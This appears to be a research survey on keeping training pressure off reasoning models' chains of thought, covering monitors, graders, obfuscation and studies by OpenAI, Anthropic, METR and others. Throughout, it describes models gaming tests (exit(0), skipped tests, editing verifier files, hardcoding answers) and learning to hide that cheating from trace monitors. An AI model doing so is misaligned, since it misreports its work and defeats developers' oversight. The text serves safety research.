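# Keeping training pressure off an AI model's reasoning: separations between reasoner, monitor, grader and answer writer

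## How training pressure reaches a model's reasoning

A reasoning model is a large language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. This text is the reasoning trace, or trace, which much of the literature calls the chain of thought (CoT). The answer may be a reply to a user or an action, such as a command typed into a terminal, with a sentence or two of explanation.

Developers usually train such models in two stages. In the first, which *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes, the model learns the format from examples that pair a prompt with a written trace and a correct answer. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (a program or another model) scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more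 likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. In the simplest version, this score, called the reward, depends only on the answer. Nobody corrects the trace there, and it changes only because some traces lead to better answers than others.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare reasoning traces to a network's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce an output. Training shapes both through their contribution to the final answer, without supervising either directly. A trace can therefore contain things that training would discourage in an answer, such as a plan to cheat. This was much less true of earlier chatbots that users prompted to think step by step, because their reasoning had to look as helpful and harmless as any other output.

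Developers read traces for that reason. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning and then did so. Traces also help developers notice when a test score reflects memorised answers, a bug in the test software, or a model's recognition that it is being tested. A monitor is a model or person that reads traces or actions to detect misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the trace what the model is doing and why. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that a monitor that could read traces caught reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading to get a high score) much better than one that saw only actions and outputs. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) lists trace monitoring among the company's layers of defence, alongside safety training, behavioural testing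 and code review by AI agents.

A trace is useful to a monitor only while the model has no incentive to make it look good. If training creates such an incentive, the model may continue the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch but stop revealing it in the trace, which is called obfuscation.

### One coding task, from prompt to update

*Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, a July 2025 research note from the MATS research programme, describes a task in which a small language model, Qwen3-4B, is given a grid of zeros and ones and asked for the size of the largest connected block of ones. The model has a terminal and submits its number by running `verifier.py`, the only file in its directory. The file stores the expected answer in a variable named `GROUND_TRUTH`, but the researchers shifted that answer by a random amount, so a correct count always fails. To pass, the model has to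 open the file and copy the number, or rewrite the file so that it accepts any answer.

The model first writes a trace, in which it might count the cells and then consider looking inside the file. A separate model, called a paraphraser, could reword the trace before the reasoning model or any other model generates anything further from it. The rewording is meant to preserve the trace's plain meaning while removing any hidden message.

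Then the model writes its answer, which in this task is a command and a short explanation of why the model ran it. Usually the same weights produce both the trace and the answer. The Mind and Face design (formerly Shoggoth and Face) instead uses one model, the Mind, to write the trace and another, the Face, to read the trace and write the answer.

Graders then score the submission. One grader is a few lines of code that check whether the submitted number matches. One version of the experiment added a second grader, a language model that lowered the score when the explanation mentioned reading the verifier's code. A deduction for something in the answer is called an output penalty. The language-model grader received neither the trace nor the text of the command. In large training runs, graders often work from transcripts, so a developer who wants to hide the raw reasoning from them has to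 remove it before they receive the transcript.

The update changes the model's weights according to the score. The research note uses REINFORCE, an algorithm that shifts the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attempt according to the attempt's total score. This applies to both the trace and the answer, so a deduction for a phrase in the explanation also changes the probability of the trace that came before it. Reward targeting instead updates the trace on task success only, and the answer on task success plus the output penalty.

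A monitor can read the trace during training or after release. In this task, it would catch the cheating if the trace mentions opening the file. A developer can send the monitor's verdict to an engineer, or use it to block the command, without affecting what the model learns. But if the developer feeds the verdict into the reward, the monitor becomes a grader, so keeping the two separate means keeping monitor verdicts out of the reward.

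### Five routes to the trace

Training pressure can reach the trace in these ways:

- A grader reads the trace, and its score favours traces that look good.
- A grader scores only the answer, but shared weights carry the lesson over to the trace (parametric spillover).
- Training reinforces whatever trace preceded a well-scored answer, so traces that make such answers likelier become more common (conditional spillover).
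- Developers train a new model on traces from an older one, and the new model inherits the older one's habits, including its silences.
- The reward falls as the trace gets longer, and the model drops text that it can do without.

Companies have done the first of these by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) notes that graders saw traces while OpenAI and Anthropic were training recent models. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, thinks it very plausible that two other routes matter more for monitorability than those accidents did: training on the outputs of earlier models, and feedback spillover, the common name for the two effects that start from rewards on the answer alone. A commenter on the review suggested that training on an older model's traces might do harm even when those traces were sound,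 because the new model could learn that a trace should look nice.

The evidence is mixed on whether penalizing the length of a model's reasoning makes it harder to monitor. A length penalty doesn't depend on what the reasoning says. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, though the models learned to get around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. In another experiment, a penalty on traces above a fixed length reduced monitorability, but so far this effect has been shown only on toy tasks.

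A slower pressure also acts on reasoning without involving reward. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, points out that if developers find problems by reading traces and fix the ones they find, the remaining problems will tend to be those that traces do not show.

### Reasoning the model needs and reasoning it could skip

How much harm a given pressure does depends on whether the model needs its trace. On some tasks the trace is computation, and the model cannot reach the result without writing down intermediate steps. On others the trace is rationalization, meaning that the model could have answered without it and it may have little to do with how the model produced the answer. Emmons and colleagues drew this distinction in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), and Schulz builds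 his safety argument on it.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which send information upward through a fixed stack of layers for each token they write. A result computed in a late layer can return to an early one only as text, when the model writes a token and reads it at the start of the next pass. Any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must therefore go through the written reasoning at some point. Korbak and colleagues add that people can by default understand this reasoning, since the models learned to write from human text. They call the combination the externalized reasoning property. It guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears, and they concede that the incriminating part could still be missing.

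METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) measured the difference. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave several models mathematics problems they could not solve, together with a clue to the answer, so that a correct answer showed the model had used the clue. Some clues stated the answer directly, while others had to be worked out. METR counted a clue as requiring a reasoning trace if the model, responding without one, gave the right number a probability of 1% or less. In 21,272 attempts with such clues, the researchers found three in which the trace plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out.

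When the clues were trivial, the models often didn't mention them. A second model that read the traces could still usually tell that something other than honest problem-solving had produced the answer. Across all clues, it caught 99.3% of such cases and wrongly flagged about 4% of honest solutions. METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on clues at all, and acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues more often.

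Training pressure threatens optional reporting first, as the verifier task shows. Suppose the reward drops whenever a trace mentions reading `verifier.py`. Opening a file takes one short command and no written planning, so the model can stop mentioning the file, keep opening it, and score higher than before. Nothing in the reward discourages this. But when a misdeed needs a long written plan, removing the plan from the trace makes the attempt fail, so the reward for task success discourages the removal.

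That protection has limits, since a model may learn to write the same plan in a form the monitor misses. Schulz reports that Emmons and colleagues found that models could evade a monitor completely after enough reinforcement learning against it.

A more recent result shows that a necessary trace can leave things out with no such training at all. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave the open model Qwen3-8B patient records and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They kept the cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace. Then they removed one attribute from the record, such as the patient's sex, and sampled about a thousand traces with the attribute and a thousand without. Write p₁ for the rate of correct diagnoses with the attribute and p₀ for the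 rate without it. The quantity

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is then, on their assumptions, a lower bound on the share of correct diagnoses that the attribute influenced. For the patient's sex it came to 19%, and for a field recording a query about the drug thyroxine to 24%. The traces almost never used either attribute in their stated reasoning.

The trouble is that a model may need its trace for the diagnosis without needing it for the attribute. Bürger and colleagues therefore replace the two-way distinction with levels:

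| Level | What the model needs the trace for |
|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing: it may be able to answer without one |
| 1 | Reaching the answer |
| 2 | Processing the property that the monitor looks for, which cannot enter the answer separately |
| 3 | A run of consecutive steps devoted mainly to that property |

They found failures at Levels 0, 1 and 2, and conjecture that traces become monitorable at Level 3 if the run is long enough. Their largest model had 31 billion parameters and the properties were harmless, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a frontier model would hide a misdeed. But the levels help clarify which misdeeds a trace might reveal. Planning an escape from a server presumably takes many steps about escaping, whereas a slant in a recommendation could be spread thinly over a trace that is about something else.

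### Omission, misleading text and encoded reasoning

The simplest way for a trace to fail its reader is to omit a consideration that mattered. The thyroid traces are one example. *Reasoning models don’t always say what they think* (2025), from Anthropic, describes another. Models trained in environments with exploitable flaws learned the exploits but in most cases almost never mentioned them. A reply on the forum LessWrong objected that these exploits were simple enough to need no written reasoning, whereas scheming against a developer would probably need a good deal of it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds that leaving a hint unmentioned does not by itself make a trace unfaithful, because no step-by-step narrative can record everything a network computes. Both objections are fair, but they only partly reassure someone who is monitoring for the omitted consideration.

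Misleading text is worse for the reader than an omission in one respect. An omission may leave a visible gap, such as a number that nothing earlier in the trace explains, whereas misleading text fills the gap with something false. METR illustrates this with an invented trace in which a model that has used a clue attributes the calculation to a dream. A reader can still recognise the arithmetic because the trace shows it, but couldn't if the model had given only the number and credited it to divine inspiration.

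In encoded reasoning, the trace contains the relevant thought, but the text's apparent meaning does not reveal it. Schulz distinguishes three forms. In linguistic drift, the model's wording moves away from ordinary language until outsiders cannot follow it, and he notes that OpenAI's o3 already used familiar words in odd senses. Steganography hides a message in text that reads normally, for instance in the choice between synonyms. Alien reasoning uses concepts that no human has, so it has no simple translation. As of October 2025, Schulz had found no demonstration that current models encode their reasoning to a significant degree unless instructed or trained to.

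The kind of pressure probably affects which form appears. According to Schulz, a monitor that penalises certain topics pushes the model towards new ways of talking about them, while one that penalises anything suspicious or incomprehensible pushes it towards steganography. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the model close to its behaviour before reinforcement learning. This restrains drift, but it may favour steganography, because the model can change what conventional sentences mean without incurring the penalty. The choice of remedy also depends on the form, since a paraphraser can scramble a code but cannot restore reasoning that the model left out.

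### The position paper of 2025

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues, a group of some forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, universities and smaller organisations, published a joint paper on reading a model's reasoning traces. They argue that doing so is an unusual opportunity for AI safety and that the opportunity may not last. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever were among the paper's endorsers.

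There are two arguments that monitoring a model's reasoning is useful. First, models must think out loud to do hard tasks, and the gravest harms probably require hard tasks. Second, models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to, which lets a monitor notice things it would otherwise miss. The paper leaves open how much of monitoring's success so far depends on the need and how much on the tendency. This matters because, according to the paper, the tendency is the part that incentives are likely to override.

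They see several ways to lose the opportunity. Much more reinforcement learning could make traces less like readable English. Developers could train the trace directly, to make it shorter, more polite or more orderly, or influence it indirectly by rewarding answers that look good. New architectures could let models reason at length in their activations without writing anything down. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives a similar list. It adds that rewarding answers could change the trace because a model may find high-scoring answers more easily if it avoids lines of thought that can lead to low-scoring ones.

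Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents that accompany a model's release), and weigh them in decisions about training and deployment. That could mean going back to an earlier version of a model if its traces have become harder to read. OpenAI has since added results from its monitorability tests to the system cards of several models, going back as far as o3. Korbak and colleagues would let a developer accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic gain in alignment, and they think it plausible, though far from clear, that supervising the reasoning itself could make models substantially safer. They do not recommend for or against showing traces to users. Users could report problems, but public traces would also give companies legal and reputational reasons to make the traces look safe.

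## Keeping the reasoning monitor out of the reward

The simplest separation is to keep the monitor's verdict out of the reward. The monitor may still read traces and raise alarms, and the model and its graders stay as they are. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, March 2025) gave this rule its first experimental support. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the popular version, which is to train on what the model produces but never on the technique used to find out how it got there. This version covers tools that read a network's activations as well as tools that read traces.

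The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, takes a softer line than Mowshowitz. Its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that, all else equal, developers prefer not to train traces to "look nice". A company can also break the rule unintentionally. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how this happens when graders see traces by accident.

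### Two ways to earn a clean trace

Suppose a model has to write code that passes a set of tests, and it can pass by solving the problem or by tampering with the tests. Passing earns 1 point. Honest attempts pass 40% of the time, and tampering always works. The developer adds a monitor that reads the trace and deducts 1 point if the trace mentions tampering.

| What the model does | Average score from the tests | Deduction | Average reward |
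|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to solve the problem | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Tampers, and the trace mentions it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tampers, and the trace does not mention it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the deduction in place, the model can improve its score by no longer tampering or, as in the verifier task, by tampering without mentioning it in its reasoning. The monitor can't distinguish the two, because the reasoning shows no tampering in either case. A larger deduction doesn't help, since it lowers the score only when the model mentions the tampering.

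Reinforcement learning makes a behaviour more common when it earns more than the model's current average. At the start, nearly every attempt is open tampering and the average is close to zero, so honest attempts and silent tampering both become more common. Cheating falls and the developer sees an improvement. But silent tampering earns more than honesty, and as it spreads the average rises. If h is the share of honest attempts and s the share of silent tampering, the average reward is

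s + 0.4h

Once this exceeds 0.4, honest attempts get less reward than average, and training starts to remove them. If half of the attempts are honest, this happens when silent tampering reaches 20%.

In real training, the model also gets better at solving problems honestly, it may rarely tamper silently at first, and some kinds of tampering fail without a written plan. Even if honest attempts always passed, the reward would not favour them over silent tampering, because both would earn the same reward. Which one spread would depend on which the model happened to try more often.

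### OpenAI's experiments

Baker and colleagues ran their first experiment while OpenAI was training its most advanced model at the time, a reasoning model in the same family as o1 and o3-mini. The model worked as a coding agent that received a code repository and had to add functionality so that all the unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of a program) would pass. As the monitor, they used GPT-4o, a weaker model not trained for the job. They prompted it to check whether the agent had edited the tests, skipped them, or hardcoded something to get past them.

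During the run the agent found two hacks that worked in nearly every environment. In one, it called `exit(0)`, exploiting a bug that let the program quit before all the tests had run. In the other, it raised a `SkipTest` exception from code outside the testing framework, which made the framework skip the tests. Both hacks left recognisable text in the code, so the researchers could find them with a simple search and check how many the monitor had caught. They compared a monitor that saw only the agent's actions and outputs with one that also saw the traces.

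| Monitor | Caught early exits | Caught skipped tests | Caught overall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, actions and outputs only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, with traces | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with traces | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

Precision here is the share of alarms that matched one of the two hacks. It understates the monitors' accuracy because they were checking for any kind of cheating, and a correct alarm about another kind counts as a mistake. GPT-4o-mini often gave no verdict, so its poor result may have more to do with following instructions than with judging code. Baker and colleagues print two GPT-4o misses in which the monitor identified the hack but didn't flag it, once because the agent had also written some working code and once because the skipped tests seemed to cover optional features.

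The monitor also found hacks that worked only on particular problems. The agent decompiled a reference solution left in the environment, read expected values out of a test file, and replaced the data library pandas with a fake version to get past the checks. The researchers came across few hacks in these environments that the monitor missed, but they did not look systematically.

For the second experiment, they used a less advanced model and made cheating easy to measure. The agent could edit the tests and the testing framework, although it had instructions not to. An attempt counted as cheating if the code passed every test as submitted but failed at least one after the researchers undid the agent's changes to the tests. This time the monitor read only the trace, so that the results would concern the trace alone.

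The researchers rewarded one agent only for passing the tests. It cheated more and more often, and did so openly. Halfway through training, the monitor caught almost every case. The researchers then trained a second agent that had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. Throughout training, this agent solved more problems honestly and cheated less than the first. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall (the share of cheating it caught) fell to nearly zero. In a typical trace, the agent considers some reasonable fixes and names files it should look at, then changes a test so that it passes trivially. Like opening `verifier.py`, this edit is simple enough to make without a written plan.

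Baker and colleagues also used the monitor to filter solutions, which does not change the model's weights. Each agent produced solutions until the monitor accepted one, up to a limit of 32. Early in training, the agent trained against the monitor still did better, with more honest solutions and no more cheating than the agent trained on tests alone. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating among its accepted solutions began to rise quickly, while it stayed low for the agent trained on tests alone. But by the middle of training, the agent trained on tests alone often failed to produce a solution the monitor accepted in 32 attempts, because it cheated so much and its cheating was visible in its traces.

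Weak optimisation against the monitor brought a real gain, and a developer could in principle stop there, but it is hard to know when to stop. Baker and colleagues could see the turning point because they had built tasks with an independent measure of cheating. Developers have no such measure on ordinary tasks, where the monitor raises fewer alarms whether the model is cheating less or just mentioning it less. The researchers conclude that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", meaning a somewhat less capable or more expensive model in exchange for traces they can read.

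These results cover simple cheating in one kind of environment, with a monitor that could not see the edits to the tests. A monitor that could see those edits would have caught hacks this crude. But Baker and colleagues expect models to get better at carrying out complex hacks without readable reasoning.

### When training damages the trace

Other researchers applied pressure to traces and found that they remained readable. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) offered an explanation. They divide the reward into an output reward, which depends only on what the model delivers, and a trace reward, which depends only on the text of the trace. The output reward shapes the model's computation, and the trace reward shapes the words it writes. In their account, the effect of the pressure depends on whether the same trace can both earn the trace reward and truthfully describe the computation that earns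 the output reward. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) places their work among the earlier results on the subject.

- The rewards are in conflict if no trace can do both. The agent trained against OpenAI's monitor is an example, since the tests paid for cheating and the monitor punished any trace that described it.
- They are orthogonal if some trace can do both. A reward for writing in capital letters changes how the trace looks, but the model can still announce in capitals that it is going to hack the tests.
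- They are aligned if a trace that earns the trace reward makes the model do computation that also improves its output. A reward for logically sound steps might work in this way.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the prediction that monitorability falls when the rewards conflict, stays the same when they are orthogonal, and may improve when they are aligned. They used two tasks. In one, the model wrote code containing a backdoor, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model followed a series of coin flips to work out the final state of the coins, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coins. They combined each task with several trace rewards, using both ordinary reinforcement learning and a version in which the model adapts to feedback in its prompt. Monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others.

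One of the conflicting rewards penalized length. In the coin task, it led the model to abbreviate until a reader could no longer be certain what it was tracking. A penalty unrelated to content can therefore still make a trace harder to interpret if the task requires a long trace, which may partly explain why the evidence on length penalties is mixed.

Conflicting rewards were also much harder to train on. Models start out with a strong tendency to write down what they are doing, which takes a lot of training pressure to overcome. If a model's traces still show what it is doing after an experiment, the rewards may not have been in conflict, or the researchers may have stopped training before the pressure had its effect.

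The framework assumes that the trace is informative to begin with, and it mainly concerns tasks where the model does the important computation in its trace. It is also hard to use for prediction, because a developer can't classify a pair of rewards without knowing what behaviour earns the output reward. For example, penalising talk of cheating conflicts with a reward for passing tests if the tests contain an unnoticed flaw, but not if they are sound. A developer who relies on the monitor to find such flaws will often not know whether the tests are sound.

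Zhou and Tao found that the same rewards can lead to different outcomes. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on short programming problems. One visible test determined the reward for each problem, and hidden tests checked whether the code worked. The easiest way to cheat was to hard-code the answer the visible test expected.

Two of the monitors in the reward checked how early the model settled on an answer, rather than judging the wording of the trace. They cut the trace off partway, had the model answer from the fragment, and checked whether that answer matched its final one. A model that is going to hardcode an answer can do so almost immediately, so early commitment suggests cheating. In all six runs with these monitors, the median suspicion score was zero at the end of training. In three of the runs, 9% to 16% of attempts passed the visible test but failed a hidden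 one. In the other three, 88% to 94% did. For each monitor, the runs differed only in their random seed. In the three runs with the higher rates, the model had learned to begin with generic planning or filler and to put off the hardcoded answer until after the point where the monitor cut the trace.

The third monitor read the model's activations. Its score was practically zero from the first recorded step, yet the model cheated in more than 95% of attempts in each of three runs, almost as often as in a run with no monitor. The monitor failed because the training software took its score after an added exchange about truthfulness, not at the last token of the code, where Zhou and Tao had validated it.

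Before training began, all three monitors had passed a test of whether they could tell cheating from honest attempts. A language model that read the trace and the code did no better than chance on that test, so Zhou and Tao never trained against it. Their results provide little evidence about text monitors in particular, and one small model with three runs per monitor is not enough to establish how often training goes wrong. The results do show that a developer learns little from a low monitor score once that score is part of the reward. Finding out whether the behaviour has changed requires a separate check, such as the hidden tests.

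Even if the developer follows the rule, the trace may not reveal much. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models on rewards that contradicted the instructions but put no pressure on the trace. In one task, the model was told to stay within a word limit but was rewarded for exceeding it. In another, it was told to judge pairs of answers that people had rated equally good, and was rewarded for preferring Google's Gemini over Anthropic's Claude. In the third, it was told to write correct code but was rewarded only for code that passed some of the tests and failed others. On average the models cheated in 87% of cases, compared with 5% for models trained on correct rewards, and a monitor reading the traces flagged only 18% of the cheating.

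In the word-limit task, responses could run to three times the limit even though the trace was mostly about staying within it. Exceeding a word limit takes no planning, so this may be another case of a model leaving out what it does not need to write. Keeping the monitor out of the reward removes only one reason for such omissions, so a model can still leave out anything it has no reason to write.

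### What a developer can do with an alarm

The main objection to the rule is that it seems to make the monitor useless, since the developer may not train on what the monitor finds. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski raised this objection in online discussions of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. He was already pessimistic about such models, and argued in *o1 is a bad idea* that their training rewards any pattern in the trace that leads to better answers, including patterns that work as a private language.

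Demski compared an untrained reasoning trace to a canary in a coal mine. The developer hopes the model will not learn to deceive, leaves the trace alone to have a chance of noticing if it does, and plans to discard the model in that case. He thought this made sense as an experiment but objected to it as a way of making deployed models safe. Because the company has promised not to use the warning in training, it can only discard the model or, as he thought more realistic, make excuses for what the trace revealed. Companies have strong financial reasons to make excuses. Deception is also hard to remove once a model has learned it, so Demski wanted training to keep well away from it from the start. He said, with very low confidence, that he would discourage other companies from following OpenAI in exempting traces from safety training.

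Demski also complained that one version of the plan destroyed the warning sign before it could be useful, because it trained the model to deceive. The other party replied that only a separate model that writes the answer would receive that training (the Mind and Face design), and Demski agreed that he had overlooked the difference.

His objection is partly about companies and partly about what anyone could do with a warning. On the second point, a commenter on *o1 is a bad idea* answered that a readable trace lets developers notice that their methods have failed and try others, though it does not itself align the model. The commenter added that developers should hurry, because companies may soon move to systems whose reasoning nobody can read.

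The simplest response to an alarm is to investigate it. An engineer can usually learn from the trace which file, test or bug the model exploited. In OpenAI's training run, the monitor found the skipped tests before the researchers did, though they think they would have found them soon afterward. Alarms can also help with research. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* suggests that people who can detect misalignment can study ways to prevent or remove it, perhaps even by training against the detector. A developer can run such studies on a copy of the model that will never be deployed. A repeatable alarm is much more useful for this than a single unexplained incident, because researchers can check whether a model they have tried to fix still does the same thing.

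Often the developer can then repair the environment. OpenAI's researchers fixed the bugs behind the two widespread hacks, and the rate of hacking dropped sharply each time. In the example of the tampering model, a repair lowers the score for tampering to zero whether or not the trace mentions it, which no penalty on the trace can do. The monitor's later readings also remain meaningful, because nothing in the reward has taught the model to avoid setting off alarms.

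Repairs suit reward hacking because there is a specific flaw to fix. When a model deceives its developer to pursue its own goal, there may be no single bug to fix, and Demski's objection is strongest in this case. Repairs also create the slow pressure that Schulz describes, because hacks that don't show up in the reasoning traces aren't fixed and keep earning reward. Baker and colleagues raise the same possibility but had found no evidence of it.

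A developer may suspect that a reward is flawed without knowing how. Yan and Hewitt propose a method for this case that doesn't require a monitor's verdict. They collect the model's attempts at various stages of training, along with the scores, and have a language model guess what the reward actually favours. They then put this description in the prompt during training. The models began to mention the real reward in their traces, and monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The reward remains flawed, but the developer has a better chance of seeing how the model responds to it.

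### Discarding the model

If a developer cannot find or repair the cause, the remaining option is to discard the model and train another. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, MacDermott (2025) argues that this is much safer than training against the monitor, even though it also selects for models that pass the monitor, and gives a numerical example.

In an example from MacDermott, a developer has a list of training methods that produce aligned models, ones that behave as intended for the right reasons, only 10% of the time. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but any misaligned model that fails could pass after a small change to its weights. If the developer adds the test to the training objective, that small change is the easiest way to improve the score, so a model that passes is probably still only about 10% likely to be aligned.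 MacDermott offers this as an intuition, since nobody can say exactly what path training will take.

If the developer instead keeps the test until training is over and discards every model that fails, the answer follows from Bayes' rule:

P(aligned | passes) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

The difference is what carries over from one attempt to the next. When the verdict is part of the reward, it changes the weights, so each attempt starts from a model that has already learned a little about evading the test. After a discard, the developer starts again with a different method, and the new model keeps nothing the old one learned. The tenth candidate is therefore no better at evasion than the first, and a model that passes has the same 50% chance of being aligned however many were discarded before it.

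This is still selection. The test misses one misaligned model in ten, and any misaligned model that passes is one it missed, so the developer needs a different test to check the models that pass. Only 18% of candidates pass, which means training between five and six models for each one kept. For a company whose models each take months and a great deal of money to train, that would be a severe form of the monitorability tax.

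The result also depends on some of the methods working. If none do, the procedure still ends with a misaligned model that passes, after ten models on average. One commenter on the post doubted that methods succeed independently, since many may work if alignment is easy and almost none if it is hard. MacDermott gives a gloomier case in which 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, so a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

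After discarding a model that the monitor flagged, developers remember what failed and adjust their next method rather than picking one at random. MacDermott compares this to choosing between models by their scores on a validation set, which is data kept out of training. Researchers who do this end up favouring models that happen to suit that data, but far less than if they had trained on it. The more closely each new model depends on the monitor's verdict on the last, the closer discarding comes to training. A company that rejects one model and rethinks its data has learned little about how to fool the monitor. If it makes hundreds of small variations on the same model and keeps whichever one the monitor flags least, it is roughly doing reinforcement learning by hand.

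Some people would relax the rule. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that nearly everything in an ordinary training objective correlates somewhat with alignment, so developers already train on many imperfect signs of it. It recommends deciding case by case which signs to train on and which to hold back for measurement. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) tentatively favours training on more of these signs, while granting that this also partly optimises for misbehaviour the developer cannot see. OpenAI's results somewhat support this view, since the agent trained against the monitor did behave better, especially at first.

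How much that gain is worth depends on what the developer relies on for safety. A developer who trusts the model's values and hardly uses the monitor loses little by training on it. Today's developers do rely on monitors, and they risk making them ineffective by training on them to fix minor faults. A company might train against its monitor to get rid of sloppy code and then find that it can no longer detect something worse. It could train on one monitor and keep another in reserve, but the two would have to examine different things. If both read the same trace, a model that has learned to keep its cheating out of the trace evades both.

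## Hiding the raw reasoning from graders

Even when no monitor affects the reward, training can teach a model to write traces that please its graders, because the graders may be able to read them. A language model that grades code may give an attempt a lower score when the trace talks about cheating, even if nobody asked it to judge the trace. Grader blinding prevents this by withholding the trace from graders. It requires no change to the model or the training algorithm, and it removes the most direct way for the reward to influence the trace. But graders at both Anthropic and OpenAI have read traces during the training of models that the companies later released.

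### What a grader receives

Training software records each attempt as a transcript containing the task, the reasoning trace, any commands with their results, and the answer. An agent usually reasons again after each command, so the reasoning in a long attempt is scattered between its actions. The software marks each stretch of reasoning so that other programs can identify it. To hide the reasoning from a grader, the developer deletes every marked stretch from a copy of the transcript and gives the grader only that copy. Monitors and investigators can still use the full version.

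Some graders check whether the work is correct, for instance by running tests or comparing a numerical answer with the right one. Others are preference models, which score how much people would like a response. Developers train them on people's choices between pairs of responses.

The effect of showing a grader the trace depends on how the grader works. A program that runs unit tests on the submitted code gives the same score with or without the trace. A program that searches the text for the correct number might find it in the trace and reward a model that considered the right answer but then gave a wrong one. Preference models and other language models can change their scores because of anything in the trace, including doubts, crude wording or a plan to skip the tests.

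Suppose a preference model scores an answer 7 out of 10 when given only the answer, and 6 when also given a trace in which the reasoning model admits to guessing. The user would get the same text in both cases. Over many attempts, though, traces without the admission score a point higher, so the reasoning model learns to leave it out but has no incentive to guess less.

Blinding the grader also makes cheating harder to catch, because the reasoning trace often contains the best evidence of it, as it did in OpenAI's experiment with coding agents. A grader that sees only actions and outputs will reward some cheating that it could otherwise have caught. To find that cheating, the developer needs a separate monitor whose output doesn't affect the reward.

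Deleting the marked text does not remove reasoning that the model writes elsewhere. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between the thinking field and the output, and sometimes do their thinking in the output. Graders have to read the output, so they read that reasoning too. He suspects that the resulting feedback spillover has shaped the models' reasoning traces more than any accidental exposure has.

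Even when graders cannot see the traces, other programs that select training data may. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the dangers of its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes filters that could read traces. Anthropic applied them to some of the earlier models' transcripts it used for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. A filter gives no reward, but it can affect training in a similar way. If it discards transcripts whose traces mention cheating, it keeps those in which the model cheated without mentioning it, and the new model learns from them.

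Anthropic also identifies an influence from earlier models. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some models at the start of this chain had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from current graders does not remove habits that a model has already inherited. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jakub Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that both reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its trace.

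### One rule and many environments

A reinforcement learning environment is a set of tasks with its own instructions, tools and reward code. Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic had many groups building environments in parallel, that any group could mistakenly pass reasoning traces to its grader, and that nobody was responsible for checking all the environments. Redwood calls this wild speculation, but it fits Anthropic's description of its largest exposure, which affected only three areas of training.

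A small error rate is enough to cause trouble. Suppose a company trains on 200 environments, and the team behind each one has a 99% chance of removing the trace correctly. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that every environment is correct is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

In the other 87% of cases, at least one grader sees the reasoning traces, and one faulty environment can produce many episodes (single attempts at a task).

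The mistake is hard to notice because a grader that receives extra text still returns a score, and the model still gets better at the tasks. A change in how candid the traces are could easily look like an ordinary effect of training. Redwood points out more generally that training can compensate for many technical faults, which makes them hard to see even though they still affect the model's behaviour.

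A company can rely less on each team to remove reasoning traces by deleting them in the shared code that sends every transcript to a grader. A team would then have to make a deliberate change for its grader to see the traces. Some reasoning could still get through, for example if an agent copies its thoughts into a log file that the grader reads.

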